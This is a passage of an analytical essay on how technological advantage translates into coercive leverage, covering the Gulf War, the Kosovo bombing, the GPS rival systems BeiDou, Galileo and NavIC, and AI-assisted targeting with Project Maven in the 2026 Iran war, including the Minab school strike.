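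Iraqi incompetence alone could not explain the low coalition losses. Other armies, such as the Italians who fought the British in North Africa in 1941, had been about as badly outclassed in skill, yet the winners' losses had been at least ten times higher. Biddle concluded that technology and skill had multiplied each other's effects.

The reconstructed battle, named 73 Easting after a line on the map, began on February 26 when a small American force ran into a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. One American unit of nine tanks and twelve lighter armoured vehicles destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other vehicles in about forty minutes. By the end, the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles, and Iraqi fire had destroyed one American vehicle.

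The Iraqis had made two serious mistakes. First, they had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles could not stop a modern shell, and on a flat plain they showed the attackers where to aim. Second, Iraqi lookouts failed to warn the main force. Tank crews had learned during weeks of bombing to shelter away from their vehicles, so when the first shells landed, many apparently thought it was another air raid and stayed out of their tanks.

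Analysts then simulated the battle on a computer, correcting Iraqi mistakes and removing American advantages one at a time. The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles.

| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning | All, as in the real battle | 2 |
| Poor positions only | All | about 2 |
| No warning only | All | 5 |
| Neither | All | almost 50 |
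| Both | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions only | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Both | No thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Both | All, but the attackers arrive strung out | more than 25 |

Correcting only the poor positions raised American losses by three vehicles, and correcting only the lack of warning raised them by practically none. Correcting both raised them by nearly fifty, far more than the two separate effects combined. When only one mistake was corrected, the Americans could still fire at long range or catch the tanks unmanned, and either was enough to win easily.

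On this evidence, advanced technology makes an enemy's mistakes more damaging but helps much less against a skilled enemy. Biddle concluded that the United States should not pay for new weapons by cutting training.

People who believed in the revolution could draw another lesson from the same table. If one mistake is enough to destroy a defending force, few armies would survive, so the technological advantage is very large. The simulation also covers only one tank battle, at a range of about two kilometres or less. It shows little about the strikes deep behind the front for which the Americans had designed the reconnaissance-strike complex. But Biddle's main point is still right. The size of a technological advantage depends on the opponent's skill, and Iraq was a poor guide to how a stronger opponent would do.

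### Leverage over Iraq and Serbia

American leaders expected the victory to bring influence well beyond Kuwait. *A Less than Splendid Little War*, in The Wilson Quarterly, recounts that President George H. W. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote of keeping the "strings of control" in American hands. Precision weapons looked better suited to coercion than the atomic bomb had been, because a state could use them repeatedly, with little risk to its own soldiers and fewer civilian deaths.

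The threat of war had not persuaded Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait, but five weeks of bombing led him to make a partial concession. On February 22, 1991, Iraq accepted a Soviet plan to withdraw over three weeks. Bush rejected the terms and sent in the ground forces.

After the war Iraq had to accept UN weapons inspectors, and American and allied aircraft patrolled much of its airspace. The threat of force worked best when the demand was narrow. In October 1994, for example, Republican Guard divisions moved towards Kuwait again. The United States rushed forces to the region, and Iraq pulled the divisions back. The next month it formally recognised Kuwait's border.

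The United States had less success with its broader demands on Iraq. RealClearHistory's *Gulf War 'Success' Bred American Hubris* (2022) criticises the haphazard way in which the United States ended the war. At the ceasefire talks the American commander let Iraq keep flying helicopters, which it then used to crush uprisings at home. Saddam obstructed weapons inspectors for years, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days to punish him. The inspectors had left before the attack and stayed out for almost four years. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in the 1990s. The inspections, sanctions and threats had therefore achieved more than Washington believed at the time, but they never removed Saddam or gave the United States confidence that he had complied. The National Interest's *America's Success in the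 Gulf War Forever Changed the World* describes the twelve years between the wars as a political problem that the victory had left unsolved.

Serbia made a larger concession. Early in 1999 its leader, Slobodan Milošević, refused to accept a NATO force in Kosovo, a Serbian province where his troops were fighting Albanian rebels. NATO began bombing on March 24 and lost no one in combat. Many of its leaders expected Milošević to yield within days, but the campaign lasted 78 days, and Serbian forces drove more than 800,000 Albanians out of Kosovo during it. In June he withdrew his troops and let the NATO force in.

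The Serbian army survived cheaply by hiding its tanks in woods and villages, building decoys, and keeping most air defence radars switched off so that missiles could not home in on them. It also shot down an American stealth aircraft with a missile system designed in the Soviet Union around 1960. NATO did more to change Milošević's mind by bombing bridges, power stations and factories in Serbia than by attacking his army. Russia also withdrew its support for him, and NATO governments began to discuss an invasion. His concession was partial, because NATO dropped an earlier demand for free movement throughout Yugoslavia.

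Carter Malkasian, a historian of American wars, notes in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that local forces were fighting on the ground in Bosnia and later in Kosovo. Americans still concluded that they could achieve their aims largely from the air.

In both Kuwait and Kosovo, the threat failed, and only weeks of bombing produced a concession. Part of the reason may be that precision weapons put few of the attacker's own forces at risk, which is also what made them attractive. A government that can bomb without losing anyone can easily carry out its threat, but the target learns little about whether that government would also accept the losses of a ground war, so Saddam and Milošević could both hope to outlast the bombing.

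### China's reply

China had more reason to worry than Iraq's neighbours did. Its large army relied on old equipment and had prepared mainly to wear down an invader, much as Iraq had hoped to do. The United States was also the country most likely to oppose China in a war over Taiwan.

Chinese officers accepted the idea of a revolution in warfare and concluded that they needed better technology and closer cooperation between the army, navy and air force. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) argues, following Biddle, that the officers gave too little weight to the skill of the American troops. They did write about improving their own personnel, but treated this as less important.

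| Year | Step | Years after the Gulf War |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | New strategic guidelines for "high-technology" local wars | 2 |
| 1999 | Faster weapons development after the Belgrade embassy bombing | 8 |
| 2004 | Guidelines revised for "informatized" war | 13 |
| 2007 | Missile destroys a satellite in orbit | 16 |
| 2010 | US commander judges an anti-ship ballistic missile ready for early use | 19 |

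Under the guidelines of January 1993, China's armed forces were to prepare for short, intense wars near the country's borders against an enemy with advanced weapons. The Gulf War was one of several reasons for this. The collapse of the Soviet Union had removed the danger of an invasion from the north, and Chinese leaders were increasingly afraid that Taiwan would declare independence. In March 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. China finished its announced exercises anyway, but it had no good way to threaten the carriers.

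On May 7, 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The guidance had worked, but the United States said it had used the wrong location for its intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency nearby, and apologised. Few people in China believed this. Jiang Zemin, China's leader, ordered faster work on weapons that could hurt a stronger opponent, in a programme that became known as Project 995, after the year and month of the bombing. An American strike on Chinese citizens made the danger much more concrete to China's leaders than Iraq's defeat had.

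China's 2004 guidelines used the term "informatized" war for war in which the networks connecting sensors, commanders and weapons largely decide the outcome. The doctrine called for China to build such networks and to attack the enemy's. An army that depends on satellites to find targets, send orders and guide bombs can lose much of its advantage if it loses them. In January 2007 China showed that it could destroy a satellite by hitting one of its own old weather satellites more than 800 kilometres up. In 2019 it added the term "intelligentized" war for warfare with AI.

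China developed the DF-21D, an anti-ship ballistic missile, in reply to American aircraft carriers. It has a range of about 1,500 kilometres and a warhead that can steer towards a ship as it comes down. In December 2010 Admiral Robert Willard, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said that it had reached an early operational stage, although China had not yet tested the whole system against a moving ship at sea. The missile costs a tiny fraction of what a carrier does, and it may be useful even without sinking one, by keeping carriers so far away that their aircraft cannot easily reach the fighting.

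These were offsetting replies, but they also required China to match much of the American system. An aircraft carrier can move more than ten kilometres while a missile is in flight, so to hit a carrier China needs satellites and long-range radars to find it, computers to combine their data quickly, and a warhead that can correct its own aim. Together these make up a reconnaissance-strike complex. Chinese forces also need to know their own positions precisely, and in the 1990s the best way to do that was the US military's GPS.

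## Satellite navigation: one country's system and the rivals it produced

The Global Positioning System (GPS) belongs to the American armed forces, who built it to guide their own ships, aircraft and weapons. By the 1990s anyone with a receiver could use it for free, including armies that might fight the United States. Those armies then relied on a service that the United States could degrade or cut off. The Soviet Union had started GLONASS during the Cold War, and China, the European Union and India followed with BeiDou, Galileo and NavIC. There is little evidence for the popular claim that China and India built their systems because the United States had cut off their GPS.

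### How GPS gives a position, and how to withhold it

The idea for satellite navigation came from Sputnik. American physicists worked out the satellite's orbit by listening to its radio signal from a known location, then realised that someone who knew the orbit could use the signal to work out their own location. The Pentagon approved GPS in 1973, launched the first satellite in 1978 and declared the system fully operational in 1995.

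Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get the distance. A delay of 0.07 seconds means the satellite is about 21,000 kilometres away. Distances to three satellites would be enough to fix a position if the receiver's clock were perfect. But receivers use cheap clocks, and an error of a millionth of a second changes every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore has four unknowns, three coordinates and its own clock error, and needs a fourth satellite to solve for them.

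From 1990 the United States added small, changing errors to the civilian GPS signal, a practice it called selective availability. Military receivers held a key that removed the errors. Other receivers were accurate to about 100 metres, enough to steer a ship but not to hit a building.

The policy soon caused trouble for the United States itself. In the Gulf War it had too few military receivers and gave many of its troops civilian ones, so it switched the errors off. Users could also get around the errors at low cost, because a ground station that knows its exact position can measure the error and broadcast a correction. By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was doing this for ships. President Clinton ended selective availability on May 1, 2000, which made civilian receivers up to ten times more accurate, according to his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System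 Signals* (2000). In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on its GPS website.

Clinton kept another form of control, noting in the same announcement that American forces could deny GPS in a particular region. Each satellite serves more than a third of the earth's surface, so its operators cannot switch off the signal for one country alone. Forces near the fighting can instead transmit noise on the civilian frequency, which easily drowns out the faint signal from space. For this to work, their own military signal must use a different part of the radio spectrum.

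### Three missiles off Taiwan

In March 1996, during a crisis in which the United States sent two aircraft carriers towards Taiwan, China fired three missiles into the sea about 18 kilometres from a Taiwanese military base. The first hit its target, but the Chinese military lost track of the second and third. An unnamed retired officer said the United States had caused this by disrupting GPS, and that the "unforgettable humiliation" led China to build BeiDou. The story became public thirteen years later in Chan's South China Morning Post article, *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*.

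BeiDou was already under way by then. Chinese engineers had proposed a satellite navigation system in the 1980s, and the government dates the start of work to 1994, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou And Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation*. The missile firings therefore cannot have started the programme, though they could have made it more urgent or brought it more funding.

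The claim is also doubtful because the article blames the 1996 crisis on a "state-to-state" formula for relations with Beijing that Taiwan's president did not propose until 1999. A later South China Morning Post article still relied on unnamed military sources and mentioned only "suggestions" of American interference. Missiles also fail for ordinary reasons. Jamming strong enough to affect them should have disrupted nearby ships and airliners, but neither article mentions such disruption.

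An earlier incident fits the dates better. In 1993 the United States suspected a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stranded in the Indian Ocean for 24 days, and an inspection found no such cargo. China alleged that the Americans had jammed the ship's GPS. That charge is also unproven, but Chinese leaders had reason to worry even without proof, because they were preparing for a war in which their most likely opponent owned the navigation system.

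### India and the Kargil war

In the spring of 1999 Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove most of them out by late July. According to a story common in India, the United States refused to provide GPS data during the fighting, and India built its own system as a result.

Lele (2016), of an Indian defence research institute, found no public official information to support this claim. The story circulates mainly in the press. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* cites a 2014 Times of India article, published fifteen years after the war, which reported that Washington had denied India "vital satellite information". That phrase could equally refer to photographs, the encrypted military signal or ordinary GPS.

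Indian pilots certainly had GPS during the war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air War at the Top of the World* (2012), some flew MiG-21s with such basic equipment that they bombed at night using stopwatches and GPS receivers. Other crews switched from diving at their targets to GPS-aided bombing in level flight from safer heights, which accounted for much of the air force's improvement. They used a signal that the United States was still degrading for all civilian users. Washington, which was pressing Pakistan to withdraw, also had little reason to single India out.

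India's space agency, ISRO, proposed a navigation system in 2004, five years after the war. The cabinet approved it in May 2006 at a cost of 14.2 billion rupees, or $316 million. SpaceNews reported at the time that the system would reduce India's dependence on GPS. Reducing that dependence was a sufficient motive whether or not there was an incident at Kargil, though the memory of the war may have helped win support for the system.

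### Europe's quarrel with its protector

Europe had less reason than China to fear that the United States would cut off its satellite signals, since most members of the European Union were also in NATO. The first plans for Galileo were largely about transport. In January 1998 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a navigation network that would serve all of Europe, including the far north, at an acceptable price. It issued another paper on February 10, 1999, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to SEC(2004)640* (2004). NATO began bombing Serbia six weeks later, so Europe's reliance on American forces in that war cannot have been the original motive either.

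Galileo was also meant to have an encrypted service for governments, which would keep working in a crisis when other signals might not. Its planned frequencies overlapped with those of the M-code, a new military GPS signal, so American forces would be unable to jam Galileo without jamming their own signal. On December 1, 2001, Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy secretary of defense, wrote to European defence ministers to object. His letter, quoted in AFP's *US Warns EU About Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001), asked them to raise the matter with their transport colleagues before a meeting on December 7.

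At that meeting six countries, including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, opposed releasing €450 million for Galileo's development, as Dombey (2001) reported in the Financial Times. The timing suggests that the letter worked, but several of these governments already had doubts about the cost. Loyola de Palacio, the European transport commissioner, complained publicly of American pressure. French president Jacques Chirac warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they gave up Galileo and other space projects, according to The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*. In March 2002 the European governments released the money.

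The Commission's argument had by then become much more military. In a note of January 2002, which Times Higher Education reprinted as *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), Commission officials wrote that the American letter seemed meant to protect a monopoly. They warned that without Galileo, Europe would lose its autonomy in defence within 20 to 30 years. They also complained that an American company would sell the encryption processors for military receivers only as part of complete receivers, at 10 to 50 times the price. The Pentagon had replied that it could not interfere in industrial policy. The Commission was promoting its own project, so it had reason to exaggerate the danger, but the note shows which fears it expected to persuade governments.

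### What the United States got in 2004

By 2003 American diplomats had stopped trying to prevent Galileo and were trying to move its signals away from those of GPS. In July an American delegation told Gianfranco Aragona, a senior Italian diplomat, that Washington accepted the European system as a reality but not the overlap, which it argued could get allied soldiers killed. Aragona answered that Galileo had to be sold to customers and needed robust signals, and he refused to hold the talks within NATO. A leaked cable, US Embassy Rome's *Galileo*, records the conversation and an American suspicion that France wanted the overlap so that it could sell guided weapons whose navigation the United States could not jam.

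The United States and Europe signed an agreement on June 26, 2004. Europe moved its encrypted signal away from the M-code, so that American forces could jam Galileo in a war and still use GPS. In return Galileo got a civilian signal compatible with the American one, which made it easier for manufacturers to build receivers that used both. Each side also promised to consult the other before requiring people to use a particular civilian system, and not to discriminate in trade, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *GPS-Galileo Agreement*.

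This was a real concession, and the Americans had wanted it badly. As with Iraq in 1994, the successful demand was narrow. The United States appealed to the safety of NATO forces, won Canada's support, and offered something useful in exchange. The published record shows no threat to withhold GPS. A rival would have been much harder to persuade. A few years later, China planned BeiDou signals that overlapped with Galileo's encrypted service, and Europe made the same complaint that Washington had made. China had pledged €200 million to Galileo in 2003, but the Europeans had kept it out of the encrypted service, so it had little reason to oblige them.

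### The price of independence

| System | Decision to build | Full service | Years between | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS (Soviet Union, then Russia) | 1976 | 1995, and again in 2011 | 19 | about $5 billion for the rebuilding of 2001–2011 |
| BeiDou (China) | 1994 | 2020 | 26 | about $10 billion, by press estimates |
| Galileo (European Union) | 2002 | 2024, when the planned constellation was complete | 22 | more than €10 billion |
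| NavIC (India, regional) | 2006 | 2018 | 12 | $375–380 million by March 2017 |

GPS took 22 years to complete, so the latecomers were not unusually slow. Most of them also offered a useful service well before their systems were finished. BeiDou covered China from 2000 and much of Asia and the Pacific from 2012, and Galileo offered basic services from 2016. Regional coverage matters most to a Chinese commander, and on that measure the American lead over China lasted about 17 years, from 1995 to 2012. The lead over Russia lasted only months. The Soviet Union had never expected to rely on an American system in a war and had copied the idea before the first GPS satellite flew.

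GLONASS also shows that a substitute can decay. Russia could not afford to replace its satellites in the late 1990s, and by 2001 fewer than ten still worked. India's system, NavIC, has had similar trouble. Six of the eleven navigation satellites India had launched by early 2026 failed wholly or partly, many because of faulty atomic clocks bought from Switzerland, according to The Space Review's *NavIC* (2026). In March 2026 another clock failed, leaving NavIC with three working satellites, one too few to give a position. A new satellite restored the service on December 4, according to Free Press Journal's *ISRO Scripts Space Success! NVS-03 Becomes Operational, NavIC Gets 4 Active Satellites* (2026), but one more failure would end it again. Meanwhile, China supplies Pakistan with BeiDou's military signals. Promising this access gives China the kind of leverage Nye and Owens expected the United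 States to have, and China can offer the access because it stopped depending on GPS.

### Why the fear was enough

A state's own satellite navigation system works like insurance. Suppose that the system costs $5 billion, and that losing satellite navigation in the middle of a war would do a large state $100 billion of harm. Leaving aside its civilian benefits, the system is worth building if the chance of such a loss over its lifetime is above 5 percent. Building it can make sense even for a state that has never suffered a cut-off and thinks one unlikely. So China and India had good reasons to build their systems even if the doubtful stories about Taiwan and Kargil are both false.

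The owner can lower the perceived risk by promising not to cut anyone off, but the promise is unconvincing while the owner keeps the power to do so. The United States ended selective availability and said GPS would stay free, yet it also insisted on being able to deny navigation to enemies in wartime. To explain in his letter why Galileo was a problem, Wolfowitz had to remind European governments that Washington meant to decide who could navigate in a crisis. American controls on AI chips and limits on access to the most capable AI models create the same problem.

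The United States loses much of this leverage once a rival has its own satellites. American forces can still jam BeiDou near a battlefield, but China can jam GPS there too. None of the documents from these three episodes shows the United States obtaining a concession by threatening to withhold GPS before its rivals had their own systems. It gained little from the leverage, and the suspicion that it might use it led to three competing systems.

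The free signal did, however, delay the competition and keep it small. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) counted more than four million users worldwide that year, and few of them had reason to pay for a second system. Italy's defence minister told American diplomats in 2003 that Galileo was a huge waste of money and that one GPS was enough. The private companies that were supposed to share Galileo's cost could not agree on terms with the EU, partly because it is hard to charge for a service that GPS provides free. The cost-sharing plan collapsed in 2007, and taxpayers paid instead.

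A small country gets poor value from building its own system as insurance, because the satellites cost about as much as they would for a large country but protect less. Japan could have afforded full independence, but at first it chose satellites that improve GPS over its own territory. Most other states kept using the American signal. Some 25 years after GPS entered full service, only Russia, China and the European Union had global alternatives, and a typical new phone used all three together with GPS.

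## AI for targeting and command, from Project Maven to the 2026 Iran war

A military has to choose a target before a satellite signal can steer a bomb to it. Since 2017 the United States has used AI to help find and rank targets, and China has been trying to build similar tools. The 2026 war on Iran was the largest test of such tools so far. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, and Iran was still fighting nine months later.

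### AlphaGo, Maven and the Chinese plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Go is an ancient Chinese game that many Chinese officers regard as training in strategy. It has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and many experts had expected humans to stay ahead for another decade. AlphaGo learned from records of human games and then from playing against itself. One of its moves against Lee at first looked like a mistake to professionals, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

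The American analyst Elsa Kania reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that the match led to high-level seminars in the Chinese military. Some strategists took it as a sign that AI could help commanders, who, like Go players, must choose among more options than anyone can work through. The comparison has a weakness, because Go players see the whole board and can't break the rules, but Chinese officers knew the game well.

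| Date | Step | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | The Pentagon begins its "third offset" strategy, soon centred on AI and autonomy | Precision weapons in Chinese and Russian hands |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | A company's research, with no military purpose |
| April 2017 | The Pentagon sets up Project Maven | More drone video than analysts could watch |
| July 2017 | China publishes its national AI plan | AlphaGo, American AI policy and the hope of economic growth |
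| July 2019 | A Chinese defence white paper says that "intelligentized" war is approaching | The spread of AI in other countries' armed forces |

Project Maven began three months before China released its AI plan, so it was not a response to that plan. It was first used to sort drone video from the war against the Islamic State, although the strategy behind it was partly a response to the weapons China had built after the Gulf War. The Chinese plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It was mostly about the economy, with a short passage on using AI for command, war games and weapons.

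Chinese doctrine distinguishes "informatized" war, in which commanders judge the situation themselves, from "intelligentized" war, in which machines do part of the judging. According to the doctrine, the side whose software first interprets a situation and proposes a response should win, and some Chinese writers expect battles to become too fast for human commanders to follow. China's armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, and their official press complained for years that many officers could not judge a situation or make operational decisions. The military might therefore have wanted AI to make up for inexperienced officers even if the United States had shown no interest in it.

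### From sensor to strike

Google helped build the first version of Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The main product is now the Maven Smart System. The fullest public description of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a research institute in Washington.

The process begins with drones, satellites, radars and intercepted communications, which produce more data than people can examine. In 2022 an executive of one commercial satellite company estimated that an analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Maven's computer-vision models look for objects such as vehicles and launchers and draw a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen.

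The system then puts this information on one map. In 2024 the version used by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Officers had previously moved information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

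Once a user selects a target, Maven ranks the aircraft and missiles that could strike it by distance, fuel and time to arrive. The user compares the options and orders the strike from the same screen. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, summarise documents and suggest courses of action. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system can also sort a target list by type and importance. It can draw up a new list from damage reports within minutes.

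The best public figure for the gain comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. An anonymous American official has said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it five times faster again, but no published data support either number. The general in charge of Air Force special operations said that AI cut the time needed to get intelligence warnings to pilots from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

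Faster software helps only until some other step becomes the slowest. Suppose finding and approving a target takes ten hours and flying to it takes two. Cutting the ten hours to ten minutes reduces the total from twelve hours to a little over two, but then cutting the ten minutes to one saves only nine minutes more.

Errors can enter at every step. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then. Even when a computer identifies a building correctly, the database may give the wrong purpose for it. The human reviewer is the last safeguard, but may approve whatever the system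 recommends. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and a faster system makes it more dangerous by leaving less time to check.

### Thirteen thousand targets

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Strikes in the first 24 hours killed Ali Khamenei, the country's supreme leader. By the American count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to White House figures that Klare cites, these included more than 2,000 command posts and related sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

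Maven was in heavy use throughout the war. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that Maven's users went through about 20 billion tokens a day at the peak, some 45 times the earlier peak. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write. According to CSIS, 1,000 targets in a day is ten times what was possible before Maven.

That comparison probably overstates the software's effect. Central Command had built its list of fixed targets in Iran over decades, former officers told Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. A large force with a long target list can strike many targets on the first day of a war even with older methods. AI is most useful later, for finding mobile launchers and quickly assigning weapons to them. How well it did this in Iran is unknown. Al-Monitor (2026) asked the Pentagon and Palantir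 about Maven's performance in the war, and both declined to comment.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175, most of them children. President Trump said on March 7 that Iran had done it. The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking beside the school, according to ProPublica.

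The New York Times (2026) reported that in March American officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected a common human error. Albergotti's sources agreed. Analysts had failed to notice new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and had missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Software that compared old and new images might have caught the changes, but nobody has established whether a reviewer asked for such a check.

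Later reports put more of the blame on commanders. CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, said commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

In September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review described to Bloomberg a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on AI (recounted in Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes (2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. As of late November, the Pentagon had not published its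 findings.

These accounts mostly describe different stages of the same failure. An out-of-date entry put the school on the target list, and neither the software, the reviewers nor the commanders removed it. Such errors are older than AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had given the weapons the wrong location. AI may have made such errors less likely to be noticed, since planners preparing 1,000 strikes for one day had little time to check each one. The September reports deserve more weight than those from March because their sources took part in the review, but those sources are anonymous, and some may prefer to blame a product rather than colleagues.

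A higher pace also produces more mistakes in a given time if the error rate stays the same. If one target in a thousand is wrong, a force that strikes 13,000 targets will hit 13 wrong ones, in weeks instead of years. Central Command responded to Minab by tightening its procedures and using more AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Using more AI for this makes some sense, because an automatic comparison with public maps is easy and would probably have flagged the school.

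### Did speed bring political results?

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the United States had met its military objectives in under forty days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. The political gains were less clear. In *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, Turse (2026) argued in June that none of the president's stated goals had been met. The terms announced that month included no nuclear deal and left the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, open as it had been before the war.

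Even those terms did not hold, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). By late November, Iran was again striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that still risked the strait, which was effectively blockaded. Khamenei's son had replaced him. Trump acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to Republican losses in the midterm elections. In July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted.

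The lack of remaining targets shows the limit of what Maven can do. It can find and rank things to destroy, but it cannot predict whether destroying them will make the enemy give in. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Iran's best reply was an offsetting one that did not require AI. Geography made it easy for Iran to frighten tankers away from a narrow strait, and a state that can do that can seriously harm its enemies even when they are far better at finding and striking targets.

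The war is poor evidence for the claim that an information lead lets a state compel a weaker enemy to accept broad demands. Faster targeting may still have helped. Without it, the United States might have lost more aircraft or taken months to do the same damage, but nobody outside the military has the data to compare. It is also too early to say how long Iran will take to rebuild its forces, or whether seeing the speed of American targeting made China more cautious about Taiwan.

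The effect on friendly governments is easier to see. NATO allies already use Maven. The Washington Institute describes reports that Central Command used a similar tool to help Saudi Arabia develop targets against the Houthi movement in Yemen. Central Command has also announced a joint military AI task force with the United Arab Emirates, its first with a single partner. These arrangements resemble the information umbrella that Nye and Owens predicted. No public evidence yet shows what Washington has obtained in return.

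### What China is buying

China's military publishes many of its purchasing notices, which give outsiders a partial view of what it wants. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a Georgetown University study, found 343 AI contracts in the notices from eight months of 2020. They included work on intelligence analysis, autonomous vehicles and predicting when equipment would break down. The study estimated that the Chinese military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the Pentagon.

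In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, free model, which gave military buyers a new option. Reuters found a dozen tenders from that year in which Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned its competitor Qwen. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco showed a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that it said could drive itself on support missions at 50 kilometres an hour, close to the speed DARPA had wanted from its land vehicle in the 1980s. Researchers at a university in Xi'an said that their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same.

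These claims don't establish how well the Chinese systems work. A tender shows only what an office hopes to buy, and assessing 10,000 scenarios quickly is of little use if the assessments are wrong. Nobody has published a test of a Chinese system under conditions like those in Iran. China clearly wants a system like Maven, but nobody knows how far ahead the United States is in actual military use. That lead may differ a good deal from the roughly six-month lead American experts see in the underlying models, because armed forces also need data, trained staff and officers who trust the software.

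Some Chinese officials have also shown interest in limits on military AI. According to ChinaTechNews, former White House official Evan Medeiros said that China refused to discuss nuclear arms or missile defence but appeared more willing to talk about AI, because its officials saw a gap that might favour the United States. If he is right, the American lead has made China somewhat more willing to negotiate. But this is one American's interpretation of private conversations, and willingness to talk is a small concession.

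### Do wars elsewhere drive great-power buying?

Ukraine and Russia have adapted faster than either the United States or China because they had to. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. It carries computer modules from the American company Nvidia that let it recognise the target in the last part of its flight. A Ukrainian system called Avengers scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Each side has also learned to defeat such tools, and camouflage such as paint and netting costs far less than a vision model. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of all targets because the rest are camouflaged.

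Kempkey and colleagues use such cases to argue that wars between or within smaller states speed up competition among the great powers. In their account, armies at war develop and spread new military AI quickly because they can see within weeks what works. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share what they learn. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Iranian-designed drones have been tested in Ukraine, and later versions have gone to the Houthis and to Hezbollah in Lebanon. Great powers then see the results, fear falling behind and buy more military AI, which may make war between them more likely.

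Kempkey and colleagues consider the first step nearly certain and the second much less certain. Cheap drones and constant surveillance have led to ruinous losses in massed tank attacks in Ukraine, which suggests the technology may favour defenders and so make attacking less tempting. Much of the new spending might also have happened without a war.

The order of events supports the second doubt. Project Maven and the Chinese AI plan date from 2017, and the 343 Chinese contracts came more than a year before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine. The growth in Maven's users also supports it. A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that the number had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000, and linked the rise to the Iran war, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). But the number had already grown from about 20,000 in May 2025 to 50,000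 in January. It therefore multiplied by about 2.5 in the eight months before January and by about 2 in the eight months after. The war made people use the system far more heavily, but the number of users did not grow faster than before.

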